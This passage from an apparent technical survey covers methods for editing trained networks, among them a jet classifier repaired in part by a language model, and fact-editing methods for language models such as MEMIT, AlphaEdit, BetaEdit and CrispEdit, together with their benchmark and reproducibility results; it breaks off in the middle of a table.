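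They then added 25 more parts, taken at random from the training images. They removed the nine new parts that mostly showed background, along with all ten of the original unwanted parts. The final network had 27 parts and the same test accuracy as the original.

The network therefore needed the tenth part only while it had no good substitute. Adding parts gave the last layer more ways to fit the same images and labels. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) handles bad parts differently. Users sort the image patches that match an inconsistent part into two concepts, and the program splits the part in two.

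### Earlier edits to a single network

Other methods change the weights of one network without describing a set of alternatives first. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, changed how a network treats a concept wherever it appears. They treat a layer as a memory that turns an input, called a key, into an output, called a value. To make a network treat snowy roads like ordinary ones, they took a photograph of a police van and replaced the road with snow. They then changed one layer so that the keys for the snowy road produced the values for the original road:

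$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}d)^{\top}.$$

Here $d$ is the main direction of the new keys, $C$ summarises the keys from other images, and the method sets $\Lambda$ to produce the desired values. If the layer is linear, its output for any other key $k$ changes by $\Lambda\,(d^{\top}C^{-1}k)$. The factor $C^{-1}$ makes the edit rely mostly on directions that seldom appear in the keys from other images. Unlike the exact edit to leaf values, this edit can change the outputs for other training images.

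This one artificial example reduced errors on real photographs of several types of vehicle in snow, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same example did not. On 246 test images that contained snow, accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a net drop of three correctly classified images. In a larger test with other concepts, editing with three examples often corrected more than 20% of the errors in classes that the examples did not include. Fine-tuning usually caused more errors in those classes than it fixed.

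Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, edit a network by switching off some of its components. Their ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, has 22,720 filters, which are small groups of weights that respond to local patterns. For each image, they repeatedly switched off a random 5% of the filters and recorded how far the correct class's score was above or below the highest other score. A linear regression on 100,000 such trials estimates each filter's effect. Their editing method, COAR-EDIT, then switches off the filters that most harm the prediction for the chosen image, compared with their effect on a random sample of other images.

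Shah and colleagues could correct every misclassified validation image by switching off some of the model's filters, with a separate edit for each image. In one case, switching off three filters changed the prediction from "keyboard" to the correct "ballpoint pen". The edits lowered overall accuracy by a median of 0.2%. If that means 0.2 percentage points, a typical edit led to about 100 fewer correct predictions on the 50,000 validation images. The side effects of the pen edit were uneven, and the images whose scores changed most also showed pen-like objects.

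### A jet classifier and one extra photon

A jet is a narrow spray of particles that a high-energy quark or gluon produces after a collision in a particle accelerator. Physicists use the pattern of particles to work out what produced the jet. Some jets come from a W boson that decays into two quarks, but far more are ordinary "QCD" jets from single quarks or gluons.

Bhimji, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *OmniLearned*, trained a network on more than a billion jets from seven datasets. It can classify jets and generate new ones, and developers can adapt it to other tasks. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and Petersen (2026), in *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics*, used its outputs to separate W jets from QCD jets, with the score

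$$F_W = \ln\frac{p(W)}{p(\mathrm{QCD})}.$$

With the cutoff set so that the smallest version of the network accepted 80% of W jets, adding a single photon with 0.1% of the jet's momentum reduced this to 54%. This could seriously distort a measurement. In a simulated sample where 25% of the jets were W jets, adding such photons reduced the estimated share to 12%.

Physicists want such scores to be infrared safe, which means that the effect of an extra particle shrinks to zero as its energy does, so a particle this weak should barely matter. Instead, the network's response jumped when the photon's momentum fell below about 0.85 GeV (a unit used for both energy and momentum). That is about the lowest photon momentum in JetClass, the dataset that contains the W jets.

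Another training dataset, JetClass-II, has a lower threshold, and 71% of its jets contain at least one neutral particle too weak to appear in JetClass. The two datasets have separate labels, so the network could reduce its loss by learning to tell them apart. When Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues added a 0.3 GeV photon to a JetClass W jet, the probability the network gave to the JetClass labels fell from 99% to 1.5%, and nearly all the remaining probability went to the JetClass-II labels.

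Detecting weak particles lowered the network's training loss, but the training data did not determine how those particles should affect $F_W$. Suppose the network gives the correct label of a JetClass-II jet a probability of 0.99. Of the remaining 0.01, it could give 0.004 to W and 0.001 to QCD, or the reverse. The training loss is the same, but $F_W$ is 1.39 in one case and −1.39 in the other. No JetClass example with such a weak photon could determine which value the network should give.

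The training data may have partly constrained the score, however. Bhimji and colleagues also used the QCD label for simulated jets from another experiment, ATLAS, but used the W label only for JetClass. If the ATLAS jets include weaker particles, they could have pushed the score towards QCD.

The flaw was worse in larger versions of the network, where the photon cut efficiency to 28% and 40%. *A Method to Simultaneously Facilitate All Jet Physics Tasks* (2025) introduced an earlier network, OmniLearn, which was trained only on JetClass and did not have the flaw. This is good evidence that the mixture of datasets caused the flaw, rather than an unlucky random seed.

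### Three repairs

OmniLearned is a transformer, a network whose attention heads weight each particle's contribution to a summary of the jet. One head gave the added photon 57% of its attention on average, while no other head in the shared layers gave it more than 5%. Replacing this head's output with its output for the original jet removed 58% of the change in $F_W$. Two other heads accounted for most of the rest.

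Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues compared three ways to repair the network:

- **Fine-tuning.** They retrained the attention layers with a loss that penalises three things: changes to predictions on ordinary jets, sensitivity to weak neutral particles, and changes in the response to real physical differences, such as a wider jet.
- **Removing a direction.** They trained sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's internal signals using a few directions from a large learned collection. One direction was active for all the weak neutral particles they added but for only 0.8% of real neutral particles in JetClass. They removed this direction, and similar ones for the other two heads, from the weights that the three heads use to decide where to direct attention.
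- **Weight edits by a language model.** They gave Claude Opus 5.5 the network's code and weights and up to 50 queries to a testing tool. It could calculate changes to the weights but could not use gradient descent. In the main version, it could also look up the desired predictions, which are what the original network outputs when the weak neutral particles are missing. Most of its repairs built a small detector for these particles in an early layer and hid them from the later ones.

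A much simpler fix, included in the table for comparison, is to delete the weak neutral particles before the jet enters the network. "Remaining sensitivity" is the average response to weak neutral particles, relative to the original network. "Physical response" is the response to real changes in a jet, also relative to the original. It was measured in three tests, and the table shows the result furthest from 1.

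| Repair of the smallest network | W efficiency with the photon | Remaining sensitivity | Physical response | Parameters changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting weak particles | 79% | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 79% | 0.06 | 0.90 | 63,240 |
| Removing a direction | 78% | 0.11 | 0.78 | 1,533 |
| Language model, median of three runs | 79% | 0.05 | 1.01 | 10,122 |

Every method changed accuracy on ordinary JetClass jets by less than 0.1 percentage points. Removing a direction altered the fewest parameters, but it also made the network 22% less responsive to one kind of real change, so the number of changed parameters is a poor guide to side effects. When Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues fine-tuned the whole classifier instead of just the attention layers, the physical response fell to 0.42.

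The accuracy figures cover only the ten JetClass classes. Weak particles help identify jets from JetClass-II, so a network that ignores them might classify those jets less accurately. After the language model's repair, the two datasets still formed separate groups in the network's internal signals, which suggests that the network can distinguish them by other means.

None of the repairs makes the classifier strictly infrared safe. Adding a photon still changes the classifier's output slightly, even when the photon's energy is hundreds of times below the threshold.

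### Effects on the network's other outputs

The repairs also helped with tasks that the researchers had not used to design them. The smallest network had nine classifiers for different kinds of jet, and the same photon had cut their efficiency from 80% to between 12% and 61%. After each of the three repairs, all nine were at 74% or higher.

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues also trained a new output layer to predict a jet's mass, and tested the part of the network that generates jets. These results are for the smallest network, and the brackets give the range over three runs or random seeds. The last row shows the original network's response to a stronger 3 GeV photon, which is within the range of the JetClass data.

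| Network | Change in predicted mass | Change in the generator's output |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.6 GeV | 3.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 5.0 GeV (4.7–5.6) | 1.4% (1.2–1.5) |
| Removing a direction | 1.1 GeV | 2.0% (2.0–2.6) |
| Language model | 1.1 GeV (0.5–1.3) | 1.0% (1.0–2.2) |
| Original, stronger photon | 2.0 GeV | 1.8% |

Fine-tuning almost completely repaired the classifier but left about half of the error in predicted mass. This may be because the fine-tuning loss depends only on the classifier's outputs, so the photon could still affect internal signals that don't influence those outputs.

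The language model's edits varied the most. In three runs with the same instructions on the smallest network, the edits left 8% to 23% of the original distance from the desired predictions and changed between 142 and 10,267 parameters. On the medium-sized network, all three runs reduced the distance to 8% or less, but two of them left the generator as sensitive to the photon as before. One of the three runs on the largest network did the same. The desired predictions for the classifier therefore underspecified the edit, because edits that satisfied them about equally well affected the generator differently.

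Removing a direction worked less well in larger networks, where more heads respond to the photon. In the largest network, 58% of the sensitivity remained, and W efficiency reached only 70%.

### Choosing a model or changing one

With Proto-RSet, a developer can estimate how much a requested edit will raise the training loss before accepting it, and the program reports when no model in the set satisfies the request. Shah and colleagues and Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues had to make each edit and then measure how much worse the model performed. Even with a known set of models, however, a developer gets no advance warning that an edit will worsen performance on unfamiliar inputs.

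The same method could in principle handle a request about a single image, such as requiring its auklet score to exceed its albatross score. The class scores are linear in the last layer's weights, so this is a linear constraint on those weights, like requiring a part to have a minimum weight. Donnelly and colleagues tested only requests about parts.

Their set is also much less complete than the lists of near-optimal decision trees. It leaves out every network with a different backbone or different parts, so failing to find a suitable model in it does not mean that none exists. In the skin-lesion example, adding 25 parts changed the answer.

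Choosing a new last layer for the jet classifier could not have repaired the generator, because the generator has its own output layers. The classifier and generator both depend on the shared layers, so changing those layers can fix or damage either one. A developer could combine the two approaches by producing several edits and choosing among them with a test that was not used to make them. On the medium-sized network, testing the generator would have identified the one run of three that repaired it.

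## Editing language models while preserving what they know

The repairs to the jet classifier corrected one known flaw, but people who edit language models often want to change thousands of facts while preserving the rest of the model's knowledge. Retraining is very expensive, so many methods calculate a small change to a few weight matrices. The methods differ mainly in how they determine which changes are harmless.

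### A weight matrix as a table

Each layer of a transformer contains a small network that processes one token at a time. The first part of this network converts the token's internal signal into a long list of numbers, $k$. A weight matrix $W$ then converts that list into the output,

$$v = Wk.$$

Researchers who edit language models write each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the latest Olympic Games", "took place in" and "Paris". They call $k$ a key, which represents the subject and relation, and $v$ a value, which represents the object. Santurkar and colleagues used the same terms when they edited an image classifier.

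If all the keys have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, a matrix can work exactly like a table. Setting $W = \sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}$ gives $Wk_j = v_j$ for every $j$, and changing one entry has no effect on the others. Real keys overlap, however. The smallest change to $W$ that gives the key $k$ a new value $v^*$ is

$$\Delta = \frac{(v^*-Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}.$$

If $k$ and another key both have length 1 and their dot product is 0.6, the edit changes the other key's output by 60% as much as it changes the output for $k$.

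The editor also has to choose a layer and a new value $v^*$. To find the layers that matter for a fact, researchers add random noise to the model's internal signals, restore the original signals bit by bit, and measure how far the original answer recovers. To find $v^*$, they keep the weights fixed and adjust the layer's output by gradient descent until the model gives the new object a high probability.

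MEMIT, which Meng and colleagues published in 2023, changes many facts at once. Let the columns of $K_1$ and $V_1$ be the keys and new values of the facts to change, and let $K_0$ and $V_0$ be the keys and current values of the knowledge to keep. MEMIT chooses the $\Delta$ that minimises

$$\lVert (W+\Delta)K_1 - V_1\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert (W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\rVert^2,$$

where the double bars with the 2 mean the sum of the squared entries. The first term is the error on the new facts. The second is the damage to the old ones, and $\lambda$ determines how much that damage counts. Nobody can list everything a model knows, so in practice $K_0$ comes from 100,000 randomly chosen facts from Wikipedia.

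### Confining an edit to unused directions

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replace this trade-off with a constraint. They look for a projector $P$ with $PK_0 = 0$ and add $\Delta P$ to the weights instead of $\Delta$. Then

$$(W+\Delta P)K_0 = WK_0 + \Delta PK_0 = V_0,$$

so the matrix gives the same outputs for all the protected keys, however large $\Delta$ is.

They calculate $P$ from the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^{\top}$. Each eigenvalue is the sum of the squared components of the protected keys along its eigenvector, so an eigenvalue of zero means that no protected key has a component in that direction. If the columns of $\hat{U}$ are the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero, the projector is $P = \hat{U}\hat{U}^{\top}$. $P$ doesn't depend on the new facts, so they can calculate it once and reuse it for every later edit.

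The two-weight model is a matrix with a single row. Let $W=(1,1)$, and let the only protected key be $(1,1)$, whose output is 2. The only unused direction is $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. To raise the output for the new key $(1,0)$ from 1 to 3, the editor can add $(2,-2)$, which gives $W=(3,-1)$. The protected output is still 2, but the output for the key $(0,1)$, which was not protected, falls from 1 to −1.

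The full objective has three terms:

$$\lVert (W+\Delta P)K_1 - V_1\rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P\rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta PK_p\rVert^2.$$

The first is again the error on the new facts. The second penalises large changes to the weights and keeps the calculation stable. In the third, $K_p$ contains the keys of facts edited earlier, so the term measures how far the new edit disturbs them. No term for $K_0$ is needed if the projection protects it exactly. With $R = V_1 - WK_1$, the solution is

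$$\Delta P = RK_1^{\top}P\,\big(K_pK_p^{\top}P + K_1K_1^{\top}P + I\big)^{-1}.$$

For a first edit with a single key $k$, this gives the output a fraction

$$\frac{k^{\top}Pk}{1+k^{\top}Pk}$$

of the change that the editor asked for. A similar quantity, $z^{\top}Pz$, determined how large an exact edit to leaf values had to be. If $k^{\top}Pk$ is 9, the edit achieves 90% of the change, but if the new key lies almost entirely in directions that protected keys use and $k^{\top}Pk$ is 0.1, it achieves only 9%. In the two-weight example it is 0.5, so with the penalty the output for $(1,0)$ rises only to about 1.67.

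### The original results

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits, in batches of 100, to each of three models: Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, GPT-J with 6 billion and GPT2-XL with 1.5 billion. One of their two datasets was CounterFact, which consists of false facts, such as that Lower Assam is in Romania. It has three main scores:

- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one.
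- Generalization is the same share for rephrased prompts.
- Specificity is the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the model still gives the true object a higher probability than the false one.

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Before editing | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| | MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| | AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |
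| GPT-J | Before editing | 16.2% | 18.6% | 83.1% |
| | MEMIT | 98.6% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| | AlphaEdit | 99.8% | 96.4% | 75.5% |
| GPT2-XL | Before editing | 22.2% | 24.3% | 78.5% |
| | MEMIT | 94.7% | 85.8% | 60.5% |
| | AlphaEdit | 99.5% | 94.0% | 66.4% |

These scores compare only two possible answers, so a model whose output has become meaningless would score about 50% on all of them. MEMIT's scores on Llama 3 are not far above that, and the edited model's text was often incoherent. After the edit about Lower Assam, one MEMIT-edited model just repeated the word "Romania", while the AlphaEdit version wrote fluent directions to Bucharest.

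On ZsRE, a set of questions and answers, AlphaEdit raised the accuracy of Llama 3 on the edited questions from 37.0% to 94.5%, while accuracy on unrelated questions stayed at about 32%. Fang and colleagues also found no loss of general ability on six language tasks after 3,000 edits, whereas the scores of competing methods fell to nearly zero after 2,000.

The drop in specificity is harder to reconcile with exact preservation. On Llama 3, the false object became more likely than the true one for more than a fifth of the prompts about similar subjects. This may be partly because the proof covers only the sampled keys. A prompt about a neighbouring subject can produce a key that the Wikipedia sample does not represent, and the edit can change the output for that key, as it could for $(0,1)$ in the small example.

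### Directions that are small but not zero

Edits can also change the outputs for the sampled keys. Each key has far fewer than 100,000 numbers, so 100,000 different keys together usually have at least a small component in every direction. $K_0K_0^{\top}$ then has no zero eigenvalues, so the only exact projector is $P=0$, which allows no edit. Fang and colleagues therefore treat every eigenvalue below 0.01 as zero.

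Suppose the two-weight model has a second protected key, $(0.05,-0.05)$, whose output is 0. The eigenvalue for the direction $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$ is now 0.005, so the method still treats that direction as unused. But adding $(2,-2)$ to the weights changes the second key's output to 0.2. Ten such edits would change it by 2.

Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, call this effect knowledge leakage and measure it as

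$$\lVert (W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\rVert_F,$$

the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the protected outputs, where $\Delta$ is the total change from all edits so far. If $P$ worked exactly, leakage would be zero after any number of edits. They made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, one at a time, and found that AlphaEdit's leakage grew steadily and was often greater than MEMIT's. This happened both with and without the term that protects earlier edits.

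MEMIT has no projection, but it could still leak less than AlphaEdit because AlphaEdit's projection is not exact. MEMIT penalizes every change to a protected output, while AlphaEdit ignores changes caused by directions below its cut-off, apart from a general penalty on large weight changes. With a cut-off of 0.01, leakage can be as much as a tenth of the length of the total weight change. One edit may do little harm, but thousands of edits can change the weights a lot and so allow more leakage.

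This relationship helps explain why protecting earlier edits also preserves general abilities. Liu and colleagues prove that in MEMIT-style editing, protecting earlier edits makes the total weight change smaller, provided no two edits pull the weights in opposing directions. The total is smaller because each new edit mostly avoids the directions that earlier edits used, whereas unprotected edits with overlapping keys keep changing the weights along the same directions.

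Other ways of keeping the weight change small worked less well. Liu and colleagues tried doubling MEMIT's penalty for disturbing old knowledge, protecting randomly chosen keys instead of the edited ones, and deleting the smallest entries of each change. All three slowed the growth of the total change somewhat but also made the edits less successful.

### Adding the penalty back

BetaEdit, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, keeps the projection but restores the term that AlphaEdit dropped:

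$$\lVert (W+\Delta P)K_1 - V_1\rVert^2 + \lambda_1\lVert (W+\Delta P)K_0 - V_0\rVert^2.$$

If $P$ were exact, the second term would always be zero. When $P$ is approximate, the term steers the edit toward the directions that disturb protected outputs least. A small additional penalty keeps the calculation stable.

BetaEdit also adds the keys of earlier edits to the protected set and recalculates $P$ from the larger set, so the slack shrinks as edits accumulate. It recalculates $P$ every 1,000 edits because doing so after every edit would be slow.

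Liu and colleagues compared the methods on up to 10,000 edits, made one at a time. They gave MEMIT and AlphaEdit the protection for earlier edits too. Their definition of efficacy is stricter than the original because the new object must be the model's most probable answer, not just more probable than the old object. The table shows efficacy on CounterFact.

| Model | Method | 300 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
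|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 99.3% | 87.1% | 0% |
| | AlphaEdit | 97.3% | 0% | 0% |
| | BetaEdit | 96.8% | 89.0% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | MEMIT | 97.0% | 85.3% | 0% |
| | AlphaEdit | 98.5% | 0% | 0% |
| | BetaEdit | 98.0% | 90.3% | 78.5% |
| GPT-J 6B | MEMIT | 97.8% | 74.5% | 27.2% |
| | AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 95.9% | 82.6% |
| | BetaEdit | 98.8% | 96.6% | 86.0% |

BetaEdit has little advantage until the number of edits is large. AlphaEdit does almost as well as BetaEdit on GPT-J, so an approximate null space doesn't always lead to collapse. After 10,000 edits to Llama 3, MEMIT still scored 93.2% on ZsRE, close to BetaEdit's 96.6%, while AlphaEdit had fallen to zero.

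Leakage only partly explains the collapse. When Liu and colleagues used either the leakage penalty or the recalculation of $P$ alone, efficacy on Llama 3 was zero after 5,000 CounterFact edits, and editing worked only with both. On GPT-J, either one alone kept efficacy at about 96%.

They also tracked performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects. Llama 3 scored 57.4 after 10,000 CounterFact edits with BetaEdit, compared with about 60 after 300 edits. Collapsed models scored exactly 10.0. The score is averaged over the four possible answers, and a model that always chooses the same letter gets 10.0 if each letter is correct equally often.

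A model can keep most of its general ability, as measured by MMLU, while many of its answers about neighbouring facts change. On Llama 3, specificity fell from 21.8% before editing to 10.2% after 10,000 edits, again under a stricter definition than the original one.

BetaEdit also depends on each edit having its own subject. The experiments take the key from the subject's token, so edits about different people or places have different keys. When Liu and colleagues instead took keys from the last token of the prompt, which is often a common word such as "is", efficacy on Llama 3 was 54.7% after 300 edits and zero after 2,000. Several edits about the same subject could interfere with each other in a similar way.

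### Reproducing AlphaEdit

Two independent researchers, Suresh and Hariharan, repeated the original experiments with the published code. Their June 2026 paper, *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the main scores for all three models after 2,000 edits. On Llama 3, for example, they measured 99.3% efficacy, 93.4% generalization and 69.0% specificity on CounterFact, all within about a percentage point of the original figures. The ZsRE results also matched closely.

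Researchers who repeated Fang and colleagues' experiments could not reproduce the scores for the quality of generated text. Fluency, which measures how little the text repeats itself, was 8 to 15% lower than originally reported. The score for how closely the text resembles a Wikipedia article about the new object was 3.4 on Llama 3, compared with 32.4 in the original paper.

A fault in the code seems to explain some of this. Llama 3 scored only 3.6 on the resemblance measure even before any edits, and the program that generates text handles prompts of different lengths incorrectly. Replacing that program brought the unedited models' scores closer to the published ones. But the edited models still wrote incoherent text, and Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the editing or another fault in the code was responsible. The high efficacy scores don't show which, because they are calculated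 from only the probabilities of two answers.

AlphaEdit also worked on some newer models, with an efficacy of 99.8% on Qwen2.5 3B and 97.5% on Llama 3.2 3B. Efficacy was only 45.3% on Gemma-2 2B, where a later step rescales the output of the edited matrix, so adding $\Delta$ may not have the calculated effect. It was 48.9% on Phi-3, but this is weak evidence about AlphaEdit because the unedited model already scored 46.4% and barely distinguished the true answers from the false ones.

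Suresh and Hariharan then continued to 10,000 edits. The table shows efficacy on CounterFact under the original, looser definition.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT2-XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the null space may fill up at around 5,000 edits. This does not explain why GPT-J recovered almost completely after another 5,000 edits, which would not free any space. Liu and colleagues measured 95.9% on GPT-J after 5,000 edits by a stricter definition, even though they edited one fact at a time. In Suresh and Hariharan's tests, GPT-J's general abilities also declined only gradually. An error in the evaluation at 5,000 edits seems at least as likely as a real collapse, and Suresh and Hariharan acknowledge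 that the recovery could be an artefact.

The evidence for Llama 3's decline is stronger. Its MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits, and its score on yes-or-no reading questions fell from over 0.8 to below 0.1. After about 5,000 edits, it also got sharply worse on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones that sound similar. The preserved facts came from Wikipedia, so the method did not directly protect this behaviour.

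### Low-curvature directions

AlphaEdit protects one matrix's outputs, even if some changes to those outputs would have no effect on what the model finally predicts. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, constrain the predictions instead. They state the problem as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{cap}}(\theta),\mathcal{L}_{\text{cap}}(\theta_0)\big)\le\varepsilon.$$

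Here $\theta_0$ is the original weights and $\theta$ is the edited weights. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}}$ is the loss on the new answers, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cap}}$ is the loss on a sample of text that represents the model's general capabilities, and $d$ measures the difference between the original and edited models on that sample.

The obvious choice for $d$ is the change in the capability loss. The Hessian approximates this change only near a minimum, where an editor could move along the Hessian's flat directions. Developers usually stop training a language model before the slope reaches zero, and the sample is only a substitute for the original training data, so the loss could change even along a direction with no curvature.

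Ikram and colleagues avoid this problem with a Bregman divergence. For an example with model output $f_\theta$, it is

$$\ell(f_\theta) - \ell(f_{\theta_0}) - \nabla\ell(f_{\theta_0})\cdot(f_\theta - f_{\theta_0}),$$

which is the change in the loss minus the change that the original slope would predict. Suppose the loss is the squared error, the target is 2, and an edit changes the output from 3 to 2.5. The loss falls by 0.75, from 1 to 0.25. The slope of the loss at 3 is 2, so it predicts a fall of 1, and the divergence is $-0.75+1 = 0.25$. That is just the square of the change in the output.

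For the usual language-model loss, the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and edited models' next-token probabilities. The constraint therefore keeps the edited model's predictions on the sample close to the original model's, whether or not those were correct.

For small changes, the average divergence is about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta_0)^{\top}G\,(\theta-\theta_0),\qquad G = \mathbb{E}\big[J^{\top}H_{\hat{y}}J\big].$$

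$J$ lists how fast each output changes with each weight, and $H_{\hat{y}}$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. $G$ is the Gauss–Newton Hessian. The approximation has no slope term, even if training stopped early. A direction is flat under $G$ if moving along it barely changes the model's predictions on the sample.

CrispEdit sorts the directions by curvature and excludes those with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share $\gamma$ of the total. If four directions have curvatures of 6, 3, 0.9 and 0.1, setting $\gamma$ to 90% excludes the first two and setting it to 99% excludes the first three. The method then fine-tunes the model on the new answers by gradient descent, removing any movement along the excluded directions from every step.

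The allowed directions are not perfectly flat. With $\gamma=0.7$, the value used for ZsRE, together they contain up to 30% of the total curvature. The procedure never checks the limit $\varepsilon$ directly, so a long series of steps could change the capability loss more than intended.

### Making the calculation small enough

A matrix with 10,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 40 million weights, so its $G$ would have 1.6 quadrillion entries. Ikram and colleagues use an existing approximation called K-FAC, which treats each layer separately and replaces its $G$ with the Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices:

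$$G_l \approx A_{l-1}\otimes S_l.$$

$A_{l-1}$ describes which inputs the layer usually receives, and $S_l$ describes how sensitive the predictions are to each of the layer's outputs. In the example, the two matrices together have 116 million entries.

The curvature of each direction in the layer is then one eigenvalue of $A_{l-1}$ multiplied by one eigenvalue of $S_l$. The program rotates the gradient into these directions, sets the entries with high curvature to zero and rotates it back, so it doesn't need to build the full projector.

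AlphaEdit allows changes only in directions that the protected inputs rarely use. CrispEdit also allows changes in directions they use often, as long as the resulting change in the layer's output has little effect on the predictions. Ikram and colleagues prove that, for the same layer and data, every direction in AlphaEdit's exact null space is also in the null space of $G$. In practice both methods use cut-offs instead of exact null spaces, so the proof doesn't determine which allows more movement.

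They first tested the idea on a small image network for which they could calculate the full Hessian. They trained it to recognise handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it on pictures of clothing while trying to preserve its accuracy on digits. Projections based on the Hessian, on $G$ and on K-FAC gave similar trade-offs between the two tasks, and all three did better than a projection based only on the layer inputs, like AlphaEdit's.

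### CrispEdit compared with AlphaEdit and fine-tuning

In the main experiment, Ikram and colleagues made 3,000 edits to the instruction-following version of Llama 3 8B. They asked each question both on its own and after a short instruction to answer it. The model wrote its own answer, and another language model judged whether it was correct. Many earlier tests give the model the correct beginning of the answer while checking each next token, which makes an edit look more successful than it would be in use.

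| Dataset | Method | Correct, with instruction | Correct, question alone | MMLU | GSM8K | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | – | – | 69.5 | 73.5 | – |
| ZsRE | AlphaEdit | 70.1% | 48.1% | 52.7 | 45.5 | 7 h 19 min |
| | Fine-tuning | 46.8% | 9.9% | 69.3 | 50.0 | 5 min |
| | CrispEdit | 80.5% | 57.4% | 69.5 | 76.0 | 4 min |
| CounterFact | AlphaEdit | 74.9% | 50.5% | 47.4 | 37.5 | 5 h 56 min |
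| | Fine-tuning | 12.3% | 1.6% | 67.4 | 18.0 | 4 min |
| | CrispEdit | 79.4% | 38.4% | 69.3 | 76.5 | 3 min |
| WikiBigEdit | AlphaEdit | 72.9% | 73.9% | 58.5 | 58.0 | 7 h 37 min |
| | Fine-tuning | 23.3% | 4.2% | 69.5 | 59.0 | 5 min |
| | CrispEdit | 77.0% | 28.4% | 69.3 | 74.0 | 6 min |

CrispEdit preserved general abilities far better than AlphaEdit on all three datasets. CrispEdit also fine-tunes the model but adds a projection, so its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning is especially informative about the projection's effect. Ordinary fine-tuning sometimes made the model repeat part of the new answer endlessly, which the judge counted as wrong.

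When given only the question, models edited with AlphaEdit were more accurate than those edited with CrispEdit on CounterFact, and far more accurate on WikiBigEdit (73.9% to 28.4%). Ikram and colleagues nevertheless describe CrispEdit as consistently the best at editing. A version of CrispEdit for edits that arrive in groups of 100 was more accurate than the standard version on questions alone in all three datasets, reaching 40.8% on WikiBigEdit, but it was less accurate when the instruction was included.

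They also report that general abilities fell by less than 1% on average, though the score on a set of science questions fell by three to four points on every dataset while the mathematics score rose. They used only 200 questions per test, so the standard error of the mathematics score is about three points, and these small changes could be due to chance. AlphaEdit's loss of 28 points in mathematics after the ZsRE edits is too large to be due to chance.

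### The data behind each estimate of slack

All these methods estimate slack from text or facts taken from Wikipedia, but they measure different things.

| Method | What it treats as slack | Data for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | No direction is entirely free. A change costs less the less it alters the matrix's outputs for protected keys. | Keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts |
| AlphaEdit | Key directions with an eigenvalue below 0.01, with a penalty for disturbing earlier edits | The same kind of keys, used once to calculate $P$ |
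| BetaEdit | Key directions that neither the original facts nor earlier edits use much, with a penalty for leakage | Wikipedia keys plus the keys of earlier edits |
| CrispEdit | Weight directions with little effect on next-token predictions | 10,000 Wikipedia samples in the main experiment |

CrispEdit apparently needs very little of this data. On ZsRE, general abilities held up well with as few as 100 samples but fell sharply when Ikram and colleagues removed the projection. The mathematics result suggests that directions with little effect on encyclopedia text can also have little effect on quite different tasks.

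Assuming the same for every ability would be risky, because a hundred samples cannot contain most of what a model knows. CrispEdit's main comparison does not score neighbouring facts, on which AlphaEdit and BetaEdit both lost accuracy. A direct check would measure how much each method changes the answers to questions about similar subjects, then compare those changes with the slack the method estimated from Wikipedia.

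## Why a successful edit can still change other behaviour

An edit request is a very small training set, often a single sentence. The edited model only has to give that sentence a high probability. Many different models can do this, and some of them answer related questions badly.

### The scope of an edit

*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) defines the scope of an edit as the set of inputs whose correct answer the edit changes. Suppose an editor teaches a model the false claim that Steve Jobs founded Microsoft. The scope includes the question "Who founded Microsoft?", rephrasings such as "Who established Microsoft?", and questions whose answers depend on who the founder was. The answer to "Did Bill Gates found Microsoft?" should now be no, and the answer to where Microsoft's founder went to university should change from Harvard to Reed College, where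 Jobs studied. Questions about the year Microsoft was founded or the name of Amazon's founder are outside the scope.

It isn't always clear what an edit should leave unchanged. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) edited a model to treat Tamil as the original language of the Spanish play *Mariana Pineda*. When they asked where the play's original language has official status, the model correctly named places where Tamil does, but it also called the play a "Tamil epic poem". Nothing in the edit request determines whether the work should still be a play.

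### What the request leaves open

All three edited models in this invented example satisfy the request about Microsoft:

| Question | Intended edit | Edit tied to the word "Microsoft" | Edit tied to one question |
|---|---|---|---|
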